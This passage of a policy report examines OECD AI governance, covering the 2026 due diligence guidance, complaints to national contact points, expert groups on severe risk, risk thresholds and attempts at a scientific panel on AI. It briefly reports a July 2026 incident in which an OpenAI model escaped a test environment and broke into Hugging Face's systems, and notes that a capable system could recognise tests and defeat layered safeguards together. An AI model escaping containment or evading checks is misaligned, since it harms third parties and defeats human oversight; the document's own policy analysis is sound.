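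The two working parties oversaw the project. They used the work of an OECD expert group on risk and accountability, which had more than 100 members from governments, companies, civil society and workers' organisations. The Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee, which is responsible for the Guidelines, approved the text on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026). The OECD released it the following month at the India AI Impact Summit, according to a notice from Australia's contact point (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). In its launch announcement, the OECD said that all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU backed the guidance.

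The OECD divides the companies it addresses into three groups:

- suppliers of what AI developers need, including data, labelling services, code, computer chips, cloud computing and capital
- companies that design, train, test, release or operate AI systems, including those that modify somebody else's model
- companies in any industry that use AI, such as banks and manufacturers

The guidance applies more broadly than the G7 code, whose detailed actions are for developers. Investors in AI companies and firms that pay people to label images are also expected to examine the risks.

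### The six steps of due diligence

The steps come from the OECD's 2018 general guidance, which applies to every industry. Companies should work on all of them at the same time and keep repeating them.

| Step | What a company should do | One of the OECD's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed | Adopt policies and make managers and the board responsible for them | Set thresholds for how much risk the company will tolerate |
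| 2. Identify and assess | Find the most significant harms and the company's part in them | Refer systems with signs of high risk for closer review |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Stop causing harm and press business partners to do the same | Release a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges |
| 4. Track | Check whether the measures work | Arrange regular internal or outside audits |
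| 5. Communicate | Publish policies, main risks and actions taken | Describe the tests it ran, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 6. Remedy | Help repair harm that the company caused or contributed to | Pay compensation or shut the system down |

For each step, the OECD also lists related provisions in other rules, including the EU's AI Act, the G7 code and South Korea's AI law. A company can use these lists to see where its existing work may count, although the OECD warns that the provisions are not equivalent.

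A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in the harm. If it causes harm, it should stop and repair the damage. If it contributes substantially to harm by another company, it should end its contribution and help repair the damage. If it is linked to the harm only through a business relationship, it should use its influence on the company responsible.

The OECD illustrates this with a firm that sells software for monitoring workers' emails and moods. A warehouse operator with a record of illegal union-busting buys it and uses the results to dismiss union organisers. The seller contributed to that harm, because the intended use was risky and the seller knew, or could have known, about the customer's record. But if a university obtained the same software for a study and secretly used it on its own staff, the seller would not have contributed in the same way. Developers of general-purpose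 models will often fall between these cases, since they have thousands of customers and can foresee some kinds of misuse but not who will attempt them.

The advice about influence is also hard to follow when a customer, such as a hospital, dislikes how its AI supplier handles risk but has no alternative. The OECD accepts that customers may be unable to leave the few developers of general-purpose AI. It suggests that they concentrate their checks on such "control points", meaning companies that many others depend on. This avoids duplicated effort, but small customers will have little influence over a very large supplier unless they act together or a regulator helps them.

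### What the guidance asks about severe risks

The guidance covers severe risks more fully than its title suggests. Its examples of high-risk uses begin with those that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or obtain. The OECD expects developers to monitor both unlikely but very severe harms and likely but milder ones, and to have a process for responding.

The OECD also gives developers more specific examples:

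- train a smaller or weaker model if they are not confident that they can train a safe one at the planned scale
- use current techniques for aligning a system with human intentions
- protect model weights and look for threats from their own staff
- set up ways to deactivate a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use
- decide before release which events would lead them to restrict or withdraw it

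The guidance's strongest recommendation is that a company stop developing and deploying a system "until risks can be sufficiently managed" if significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring. Releasing the system again should then require meeting a "high bar", and in some cases the company may have to retire it. This is much more helpful to a developer than the sentence on overriding or decommissioning systems in the 2024 AI Principles.

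The two chapters of the guidance do not list the loss of human control over AI as a risk. The OECD asks companies to set their own thresholds without suggesting any, and each company decides which of its risks is the most significant. The OECD presents the measures as examples, not as a checklist. A developer that skipped one could say the measure did not suit its circumstances, and a contact point would find it hard to treat the omission alone as a breach.

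### The garment guidance as a precedent

AI is the latest subject that the OECD has added to the Guidelines through due diligence guidance, after minerals, farming, the extractive industries, and clothing and footwear. The clothing case shows a further step that governments could take.

In June 2015, G7 leaders meeting at Schloss Elmau in Germany welcomed efforts to spread common due diligence standards through the textile industry. The OECD wrote guidance in response. All the governments adhering to the Guidelines approved it, and business, trade unions and civil society endorsed it. On 17 May 2017, the OECD Council adopted a Recommendation supporting the guidance.

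Under the OECD (2017) Recommendation, Adherent governments should promote the guidance, support its adoption by companies, and report regularly to the Investment Committee on what they have done. The committee had to report to the Council within five years. The Recommendation did not make the guidance binding on companies.

The opening pages of the AI guidance mention approval by two committees but no Council Recommendation specific to it. It has indirect support because the Council has recommended the general guidance on which it is based. With a separate Recommendation, advocates could ask each government what it had done to promote the AI guidance. However, delegates might weaken the passages on severe risks to reach consensus.

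The clothing guidance also differs in content, with detailed measures on specific problems, including child labour, forced labour, low wages and hazardous chemicals. For AI, the OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not go out of date as understanding of the risks changed. That concern is reasonable, but a factory inspector or a trade union can hold a clothing company to account for named harms much more easily than anyone can hold an AI company to a general duty to identify its own harms.

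### What civil society, unions and business made of it

OECD Watch was disappointed for this reason. After two years of lobbying with trade union partners, it said the final text failed to identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment. It also wanted a clearer warning about repressive governments that use AI. Still, it called the guidance a useful resource, praised its emphasis on consulting the people affected, and advised civil society groups to cite it in complaints.

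The unions' position is less clear. Their part in that campaign suggests that at least some wanted a stronger text, but they still gained a lot from this one. Under the guidance, companies should involve workers and trade unions when they write policies, assess risks and choose remedies, and should respect the right to join a union.

The OECD credits both business (BIAC) and the unions (TUAC) with significant feedback, but doesn't record what either asked for. Companies would welcome several passages, which say that disclosure should not impose unreasonable costs or endanger a firm's competitive position, that smaller firms can do less, and that due diligence is "not a standard of perfection". The OECD also argues at length that responsible companies will find it easier to attract investors and customers. This shows that the drafters took the usual concerns of business seriously, but not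 that business supported the final text.

Evidence from other industries gives some reason to doubt that companies will follow the guidance closely. For a study published in 2026, the OECD examined public information from the world's 10,000 largest listed companies. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *OESO* (2026), a Dutch summary, 69 per cent had policies and management systems for responsible business, but fewer than 20 per cent reported assessing the social and environmental risks of their suppliers. The same study found that 84 per cent of OECD members had introduced rules related to due diligence. If officials use the AI guidance to interpret such rules, the rules may do more to spread it than voluntary adoption.

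The OECD also planned an online tool with worked examples for particular risks and types of company. OECD Watch intends to lobby over which risks and types of company the tool covers. AI-safety advocates could lobby for an example about a developer of advanced models, since adding one would not require governments to revise the guidance.

### Complaints about technology companies

Contact points were handling complaints about software before the AI guidance existed. The British contact point, for instance, accepted a complaint against Gamma International, which was accused of selling spyware to governments. In 2025 contact points received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, which includes AI companies. The sector's share of all complaints was nearly double its historical average.

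Of the cases the OECD describes from that year, the one closest to AI concerned Uber. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about pay, safety and Uber's practice of blocking drivers from its app. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three respects. One was that its blocking practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and ways to appeal, given the risks of algorithmic decisions and allegations of racial bias.

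The process took four years and gave the drivers an official finding and recommendations, but no compensation. In that time, a company that updates its software every few weeks could have replaced the system many times.

### What a complaint against an AI developer could obtain

Some campaigners have considered using the procedure against the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Advocacy to OECD to slow down AGI developers*, an undated proposal by a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI, sought experts to prepare such complaints. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The volunteer hoped that questioning the companies would uncover material for lawsuits, the press and other campaigns. The volunteer had worked on an earlier complaint about a BP pipeline, and credited it and related media work with prompting a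 British government investigation. The proposal does not mention any complaint filed against an AI developer.

The questioning will probably achieve less than planned. National contact points, not the OECD, handle complaints, and a company can refuse to take part in mediation. The refusal may count against the company in the final statement, but the company does not have to hand over its documents.

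A complaint about severe risk would also be harder to make because much of the feared harm has not happened. The Guidelines cover potential harm, but SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, an older article from a Dutch research centre on multinational companies, reports that OECD Watch urged contact points to accept complaints about planned activities, which suggests that some had not. Complainants would do better to argue that a developer failed to carry out due diligence than that its model will cause a catastrophe. Due diligence was already the most common subject of complaints in 2025, raised in 85 of 120.

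A complaint about an actual incident would be stronger because there would be a known event and victim. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A complainant could compare OpenAI's precautions with the OECD's advice on security and deactivation. In mediation, the complainant could ask OpenAI to publish how it isolates such tests or to let outsiders review them.

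The American contact point would probably lead, because OpenAI has its headquarters in the United States. Contact points differ in what they offer, and only seven issued determinations in the three years to 2025. A complainant who mainly wants a public finding should therefore check whether the office that will handle the case issues determinations.

The procedure can also apply to companies from countries that do not adhere to the Guidelines. In September 2025 the French contact point found that Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer, had not followed several of their provisions. A Chinese AI developer doing business in France could face the same procedure, although it cannot take part in the G7 reporting scheme.

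Past cases suggest that complaints will achieve modest results. Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, faced a complaint about the sale of its business in Myanmar and agreed in mediation to an independent study. Talks later broke down over help for people whose data might put them in danger. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2021* (2022) found no case that year that led directly to better conditions or any other tangible remedy. An AI developer might agree to a new policy or an outside review, but a contact point cannot fine the developer or order it to withdraw a model.

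Campaigners have reason to go to a regulator first when it has stronger powers than an OECD contact point. The privacy group noyb did so when it accused Scale AI, which supplies training data, of illegally monitoring more than 900,000 freelancers. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that noyb complained in four European countries and asked regulators to fine the company, which denied the claims. The OECD guidance covers suppliers of labelling services, so noyb could conceivably have complained to a contact point, but that complaint could not have led to a fine.

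The EU began enforcing more of its AI Act in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three ways to alert the EU's AI Office. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. People who work with those companies can use a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on the models have a separate complaints channel. None of these suits a member of the public who believes a developer has neglected a severe risk in such a model, but that person could still complain to a National Contact Point.

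## How severe AI risks reached the OECD's agenda

The OECD was discussing catastrophic risks from AI nearly three years before two of its committees approved advice on when developers should stop work on a dangerous system. By March 2023, its AI staff and its Strategic Foresight Unit, which helps officials consider possible futures, had held a closed workshop with a small group of experts from industry and academia. According to notes from the OECD (2023), the workshop was part of a wider initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

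Severe AI risk was an unusual subject for an organisation whose founding treaty is about growth, employment and trade. A foresight workshop was an easy place to start because staff could ask leading AI engineers what they expected without asking any government to agree with the answers.

### The Expert Group on AI Futures

A few months later the OECD had a standing group for these questions, the Expert Group on AI Futures, which was part of the Network of Experts. The group scheduled its first meeting for 13 July 2023, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Futures*. It had three co-chairs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and has long warned that people could lose control of advanced systems. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein, who had sat in the 2018–19 expert group, was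 an official in Germany's labour ministry and had moved to the Federal Chancellery by June 2024.

Russell's appointment as a co-chair mattered for AI safety because he could raise the risk of humans losing control of AI without first persuading a delegation to put it on an agenda. Schönstein could tell the others what a government was likely to accept.

The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) acknowledged that experts disagreed about the likelihood and timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but claimed a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility and reduce the risks well in advance. It also described the work as part of helping countries carry out the AI Principles. That link probably made the group easier to justify, since members had already agreed to the Principles but not to a programme on human extinction.

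In a post about the group's membership, the OECD said it had looked for people with different positions on current AI debates and from fields as varied as health care, defence and philosophy, so the group was not a gathering of AI-safety advocates. Invitees included Pam Dixon, the director of the World Privacy Forum. About a third of the members were women, a share the OECD wanted to raise. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) noted that many international groups were examining AI's present effects but few were looking at its future.

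After a second meeting in September 2023, the organisers began to schedule meetings next to those of government delegates. The fifth took place on 25 June 2024, immediately after a session of the Working Party on AI Governance (OECD, 2024). Another followed two days of Global Partnership on AI meetings that November. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Summary* (2025) shows that the partnership's delegates could attend and take part, under a rule that let people repeat what they heard but not who had said it. Officials who would not have travelled to Paris to discuss AGI could therefore attend by staying for another session.

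### Ten risks and ten policy actions

The group's main task was to turn a long list of hopes and fears about AI into something governments could use. It identified 21 possible benefits of future AI, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policies by reviewing research, holding discussions among its members and seeking views from the public. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) focuses on ten of each.

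*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes foresight methods applied to AI. In scenario planning, participants change a few assumptions, write an account of what might follow from each version, and look for the risks and opportunities in it. One scenario might assume that progress slows, and another that AI systems take over much of AI research. Participants can ask whether a policy would help in several scenarios without agreeing on which is more likely. This makes the method useful in a group whose members disagree about AGI.

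Several of the ten priority risks were familiar ones, including disinformation, invasive surveillance and inequality. Others were closer to the concerns of AI-safety researchers:

- increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks
- races between developers that leave too little investment in safety
- unexpected harm because methods for aligning AI systems with people's values are inadequate
- incidents and disasters in critical systems
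- institutions that cannot keep up with the technology

The list of ten risks, as Perset and colleagues print it, does not include biological or chemical weapons or the loss of human control, although the item on alignment describes one way control could be lost. A delegate who thought runaway AI was science fiction could accept the list with that wording, because nobody disputes that software can do things its owners did not want. The wording also gave governments less reason to prepare for a system that resists correction.

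The ten policy actions included clearer rules on liability, disclosure of key information about some systems, risk management throughout the life of high-risk systems, and research on alignment and on testing dangerous capabilities. The group also wanted governments to reduce competitive races in AI development. Its most restrictive proposal was to "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain "red line" uses of AI. This wording is cautious, given that a red line is something nobody should do under any circumstances. The proposal also covers only what people do with AI, so it would not apply to a system that copied itself to another computer without anyone's instruction.

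### What governments approved

An item in an OECD publication can be the view of a few experts or a commitment by every member. The main steps on severe risk had quite different status:

| Date | Text or event | Content on severe risks | Whose view it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Closed workshop | Questions about future AI, within a project on existential risks | Invited experts |
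| July 2023 | Concept note for the AI Futures group | Governments should plan for AGI | The OECD's staff |
| May 2024 | Revised AI Principles | Ways to override or retire a system | Governments, through the Council |
| November 2024 | Report on future AI | Ten risks and ten policy actions | Experts, as summarised by the OECD |
| December 2024 | *Steering AI's Future* | The same lists, as an illustration | Experts, in a paper that a government committee approved |
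| January 2026 | Due diligence guidance | Help with weapons as a high-risk use; advice on stopping development | Two government committees |
| May 2026 | Second reporting form for companies | Questions on dangerous capabilities and thresholds | Each company that answers |

The December 2024 paper is the easiest to misread as a government endorsement of the actions it lists. The Digital Policy Committee approved it by written procedure, meaning that delegates agreed to a circulated text without meeting to debate it. However, the risks and actions appear in a box that presents them as "illustrative" and attributes them to the expert group. Governments therefore agreed that the OECD could publish the paper, but they did not promise to introduce liability rules or red lines.

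The approval still had some value, because officials who never attended the expert group saw alignment and racing described as matters for governments. Staff circulated the paper to committees on regulation, investment and digital policy, and presented it to two bodies working on science and biotechnology. Perset and colleagues thank the American delegation in particular for its insights. The committee approved the text about five weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the American comments might have been less helpful a few months later.

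The expert group's published list of ten risks could not have prompted the override clause in the AI Principles, because the Council adopted the clause six months before the OECD published the list. Members of the group may still have influenced the clause in conversation. It came out of the scheduled five-year review, soon after the British safety summit.

### The consultation on risk thresholds

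In 2024 the OECD consulted the public on thresholds, the points at which an advanced AI system becomes dangerous enough to require a response such as extra safeguards or a halt. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds* records that the consultation closed on 10 September. It covered thresholds based on computing power, what a system can do, and other factors. According to *Projects*, a web page by a contributor to the work, the OECD also organised a panel on the subject with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

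Thresholds based on computing power and those based on capability both have weaknesses. A regulator can estimate the computing power behind a model before training begins, and the EU's AI Act uses this measure to identify general-purpose models that need closer attention. But engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a newer model below the threshold may be as dangerous as an older one above it. A capability threshold is closer to the actual concern. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if its model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. However, someone must design a good test for that capability, and better tools may later give it to a model that lacked it when tested.

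A third approach starts by assessing how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be. This suits insurers and engineers, who already think about risk in these terms. But two competent analysts could produce very different estimates for a type of catastrophe that has never happened.

Experts, companies and campaigners could argue about these choices through the consultation and the panel, but no government committed to a number by taking part. Later, the due diligence guidance and the second version of the G7 reporting form both let companies choose the number. Under the form, companies can base it on either capability or severity of harm.

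This is far from a common safety limit. It lets governments see what limits companies set for themselves, which they would need to know before agreeing on a common one. But it also leaves the choice to the organisations that gain most from a lenient limit.

### Segerie's account of insider work

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie claims some credit for the question on thresholds. He directs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a seven-person AI-safety organisation in Paris. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI-safety researchers, he argues that people in his field pay too much attention to open letters and press coverage, and too little to private work with officials. He estimates that 70 per cent of CeSIA's work consists of memos and letters each written for a single policymaker.

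His account begins with who makes the decisions. For AI policy in France, he names the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries, and says perhaps three or four people matter. He thinks international bodies work much the same way, because the people who attend the G7 and the OECD represent governments and there is no world parliament to lobby.

The next step is to become useful to those people. Segerie says he started by arriving at meetings with prepared warnings and delivering them whatever the official wanted to discuss, an approach he calls the bazooka. He writes that this may be tolerable with hundreds of members of parliament, but it can ruin a reputation in a small circle of advisers who know one another. He now prefers to ask what an official is working on that month, send a short note about it and introduce people who can help, even when the subject is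 not his main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question about severe risks, and is then more likely to listen.

Segerie also tries to make proposals politically safe. He might tell an adviser that a phrase already appears in another official document, so nobody can accuse the government of inventing it. CeSIA also uses an opinion poll, which found that French supporters of red lines for AI outnumbered opponents by nine to one. Segerie cites it to reassure advisers that supporting the idea carries no political risk.

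These methods suit the OECD well. Because it works by consensus, each delegate has reason to fear unfamiliar wording, and borrowed wording is familiar. The methods also favour Segerie's own organisation, CeSIA, which would be among those to benefit if funders accepted his argument that they undervalue invisible work. He has asked readers to see him as a participant with an interest, and his account is best read that way.

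### Checking the account against OECD documents

Segerie's CV (2026) documents some of his access to the OECD. It lists membership of the OECD's Network of Experts since 2024 and an article on global red lines that he published with Stuart Russell on the OECD's AI policy site. According to the CV, OECD representatives also attended a February 2026 workshop on red lines at UNESCO's Paris headquarters. CeSIA's director reports that participants at the workshop reached consensus on the political obstacles.

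None of this shows that he changed OECD policy. The network had more than 400 experts by the end of 2024, and articles on the site express their writers' opinions, which the OECD's members may not share. CeSIA's other visible link to the OECD is BELLS, a test of the safeguards on large language models. According to the CV, the OECD included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD builds that catalogue partly through open calls for submissions, so a listing is useful publicity but weak evidence of how highly governments rate the tool.

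The claim about the reporting form is more specific. Segerie writes that CeSIA made sure the questions covered two subjects: protection for whistleblowers, and the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable unless a company reduces them. A comparison of the two versions of the form gives mixed support:

| Claimed addition | First version, 2025 | Second version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | Asks how companies define or classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Asks how they define the thresholds at which severe risks may become "unreasonable" |
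| Whistleblower protection | No question | No question by that name; "confidential channels to report concerns" appears as an example of staff training |

The threshold question is new, and its wording is close to Segerie's description. The result on whistleblowers is much weaker. A company could answer the training question fully without mentioning confidential channels, and the question does not cover whether the company protects employees who use them. CeSIA may have proposed a stronger question that later drafting removed, or Segerie may have described a modest addition generously.

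Neither comparison shows who wrote the words. When the OECD launched the second version, it credited its pilot and "input from individual experts", without naming CeSIA. The idea of a threshold for severe risk could also have come from the companies' Seoul commitments, which the form cites. If CeSIA did propose the question, it succeeded by taking an idea that companies had already accepted and getting it into another document. Segerie recommends this technique, which makes his account more plausible but his achievement less novel. An early draft with CeSIA's comments on it would settle most of the doubt.

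Readers of the post raised the same problem. One, who said he worked closely with French AI policy, thought CeSIA's actions were unlikely to have caused the outcomes. Segerie replied that he claimed only a few results, which the public could check. He also edited the post to say that CeSIA had been absent from the "vast majority" of the meetings that led to the successes he listed. The list still appears in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum and ranges from the agenda of the UK's AI institute to a G7 declaration that named cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

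### Public pressure or private advice

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI favours a simple process of getting people's attention through advertisements or cold emails, then telling them plainly about the danger. He thinks others were wrong to advise his group to talk about present-day problems instead. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

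Those numbers show that politicians will discuss extinction when asked. But they are only counts of supporters, and a member of parliament can support a campaign without spending money or voting for a law. How much parliamentary support can influence a government also depends on the country. In Britain, Segerie notes, prime ministers come from parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. France's president is far more independent of the legislature, and much of the country's AI law comes from the EU.

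According to Segerie, Alfour also criticizes how insiders judge their success. Segerie's main measure is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, but officials mostly cite ideas that were already politically acceptable. An adviser could collect many citations by learning what institutions wanted to hear, without making any new idea acceptable. The ten priority risks fit this criticism fairly well, since alignment was included when described as a technical shortcoming, while loss of control was left out.

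A colleague told Segerie that outside pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could work. He partly agrees, but adds that somebody still had to use the opportunity. He also acknowledges that access to a minister's office can end with an election, while public opinion and a parliament's interest last longer. In another essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he argues that advocacy now does more good than further research, and that people should judge work on AI governance by whether it changes people's minds.

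Both men want more people to talk to decision-makers, and they disagree only about which ones to approach and how soon to mention extinction. At the OECD, the two methods can also depend on each other, because ambassadors take instructions from governments that worry about voters, and only someone who follows the drafts will know which sentence to change. The 112 British lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign could ask their government what its delegate in Paris is doing about severe risks, which would not require a new law.

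### Is international diplomacy worth the effort?

A more basic objection is that neither kind of advocate should spend much time on international bodies. The best evidence for this comes from Segerie himself, who calls the American position the "ultimate bottleneck" in several forums during the previous 18 months and describes the Trump administration as hostile to AI governance at the United Nations. He concedes that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to co-operate until the end of 2028. A reader suggested that CeSIA might need a more flexible strategy.

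The divide between the US and China, the two leading AI powers, adds to the difficulty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed that summer's meetings. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD director who had described the origins of the AI Principles in 2019, was one of the contributors. The OECD can do little about this divide because China is not a member.

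Advocates can also work through legislators. Segerie, who says he has no experience of American politics, points to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, which is binding on developers, unlike the G7 code. Someone with a month to spend and a sympathetic legislator at home would probably achieve more with that legislator than in an OECD expert group.

Segerie replies that people who can reach the White House should make that a priority. In the cases here, American opposition has not stopped every step. The United States belongs to the G7, whose recent declaration named cyber and weapons risks, and American companies answer the reporting form without a new US law. International texts also save effort for legislators who want to act, as when the EU used the OECD definition. These benefits are small, but they are larger when a proposal improves work already under way than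 when it requires a new agreement.

### When institutions adopt the language of safety

Another reason for critics to doubt insider work is that an institution can adopt the vocabulary of AI safety without changing what it does. The reporting form makes this easy because it now contains terms such as "dangerous capability thresholds", but the OECD will not assess whether a company's answers are true. Governments that welcome the form and companies that fill it in can appear to have acted on catastrophic risk.

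One of Segerie's readers explained that insiders may fail to notice their mistakes because outsiders cannot criticise a bad private memo as they would a bad open letter. A clumsy adviser could damage every organisation's relations with the three or four officials who matter, without anyone learning why. The reader also warned that people who want to remain trusted advisers have an incentive not to bring up anything disturbing. Segerie says that an adviser must eventually explain the risks honestly or become a sycophant.

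He cites a joint submission to an international consultation as an example of how far caution can go. About ten civil society organisations prepared it, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI. The submission referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, because the drafters feared that officials would dismiss a letter that did. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

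The main defence of small measures is that they add up. Suppose three safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and outside audits, would each miss one dangerous failure in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in 125. Segerie acknowledges that this reasoning is flawed for very capable AI, because a system that could plan ahead and recognise when it was being tested might defeat all three in the same way. The combined protection would then be little better than one safeguard alone. He thinks legal and political measures are less likely to fail together than technical ones, but he is unsure about the technical ones.

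New language in an OECD text can be judged by whether it makes anybody do something they could otherwise avoid. The threshold question passes this test only weakly, because a developer that skips the subject now leaves a visible gap. A reference to confidential channels in a question about staff training barely passes. Compulsory incident reporting, one of Segerie's examples of achievable requests, would pass easily, but the OECD can only recommend it and a legislature would have to impose it.

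### The incidents of summer 2026

Segerie suggests that policymakers might understand the danger better from a serious warning event than from any campaign, leaving civil society to tell them what to do about it. He adds that such lessons can be narrow. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, he found that officials worried more about cyberattacks but had not changed their minds about biological weapons or loss of control.

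The OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was a closer example of lost control. The OECD was already asking companies about relevant safeguards through the second reporting form, launched in May. The form covers whether a company isolates its test environments, limits outgoing internet access to approved addresses and logs activity there. It also covers ways to interrupt a series of actions by an AI agent or withdraw the agent's authority. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI had separately named continued analysis of agentic AI as one of their priorities.

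The OECD had already planned more work on agents, so such work after July would be poor evidence that the incidents had changed its programme. A new item in the programme of work, or an urgent joint session like the one that approved the new definition of an AI system in October 2023, would be better evidence.

The incidents exposed a gap in the form. It has questions about how a company records incidents, when it tells senior managers and how it uses reports from others, but none about the incidents the company has had. A developer whose model broke out of a test could truthfully tick the box for isolated environments without mentioning the escape. The OECD could close this gap by adding one question in the next revision, and the companies that have already disclosed such failures publicly would have little reason to object.

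## Three attempts at a scientific panel on AI

Officials who disagree about whether an AI system could escape its operators' control will rarely agree on a rule to prevent it. Governments had a similar problem with climate change and created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to give them a common account of the science. Since 2018 they have tried three times to create something comparable for AI, through the Global Partnership on AI, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. People have compared all three with the IPCC, but none copied the procedure that gives governments a stake in the IPCC's findings.

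### How governments approve the climate panel's findings

IPCC scientists review published research and write a long technical report. They also prepare a short summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 governments must approve line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that this approval makes it easier for governments to build the findings into national and international policy. A delegate has probably had to ask her own experts whether a sentence about rising seas is true before accepting it, and she cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation.

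The procedure typically takes five to seven years. If a panel of this kind had started work on AI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it would publish its first report between late 2027 and late 2029. Governments can also bargain over the science. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

A similar body for biodiversity works somewhat faster. Governments decide the scope of each report at the start and usually examine the summary in less detail. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis from the American think tank CFR, puts the biodiversity body's cycle at three years.

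### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France originally wanted an International Panel on AI, a name chosen to recall the IPCC. Canada proposed it in 2018, during its G7 presidency, and France took it up the following year. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), both governments saw the panel as a check on the American free-market approach. When they presented it at the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported it.

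The first Trump administration changed its mind in 2020, partly because it wanted to shape the project and build a coalition that would isolate China. It also didn't want the project associated with the IPCC or climate change, so the panel became the Global Partnership on AI. American officials supported basing its secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation. Fifteen members, including India and Singapore, launched the Partnership that year.

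Two expert centres, rather than the secretariat, ran the research. The centres, one in Montreal and one at the French institute INRIA in Paris, organised the working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Other members therefore thought that Canada and France controlled the Partnership, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute to its substantive work.

This arrangement also made funding harder. A government can pay an international organisation fairly easily, but Brookings describes giving money to another government's centre as nearly impossible. The founders had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and the work slowed. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

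Members and experts also disagreed about what the Partnership was for. Many of the experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that officials in bodies like the OECD should do that, and wanted the experts to produce practical tools. This was probably the worst problem for a body modelled on the IPCC, because its experts had no audience comparable to the governments that have to respond to the IPCC's summary.

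In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Partnership would merge with its own AI work. The Partnership kept its name, its experts joined the OECD's Network of Experts, and the government delegates of the Working Party on AI Governance joined the Partnership. The merger brought six countries from outside the OECD into this work, for a total of 44. It also gave the Partnership's experts their first means of influencing OECD soft law.

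The merged body approved the OECD's incident reporting framework that December, but the Montreal and Paris centres had not drafted it, so the approval is little evidence of their influence either way. The merger ended the ambition to create an independent panel, since the experts now advise a committee of governments.

The Partnership's clearest success was diplomatic. It grew from 15 members to 29 in four years and brought in Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings's analysis of its weaknesses is persuasive but favourable to the OECD throughout, and someone who had worked at one of the two centres might give a different account.

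### The International AI Safety Report

After ChatGPT's release, some governments wanted a faster report on the most advanced AI systems. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned one with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI research, chaired it. An interim edition was ready six months later, for the next summit in Seoul in May 2024.

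Later hosts broadened the summits beyond safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India's in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a narrow focus on advanced risks could frustrate countries, including France and China, that also wanted their own AI industries. The Safety Report still continued, with a first full edition for the Paris summit and another in 2026.

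The British government set the rules for the first report by itself and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. The writers came from several regions and disciplines. A separate advisory panel, with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, could comment on drafts and record disagreements. In the interim edition, the Irish representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". Under the IPCC's procedure, Ireland could have withheld approval from sentences in the summary until the writers changed them. Bengio instead kept the text as he wanted it, and Ireland's objection was published as a brief dissent.

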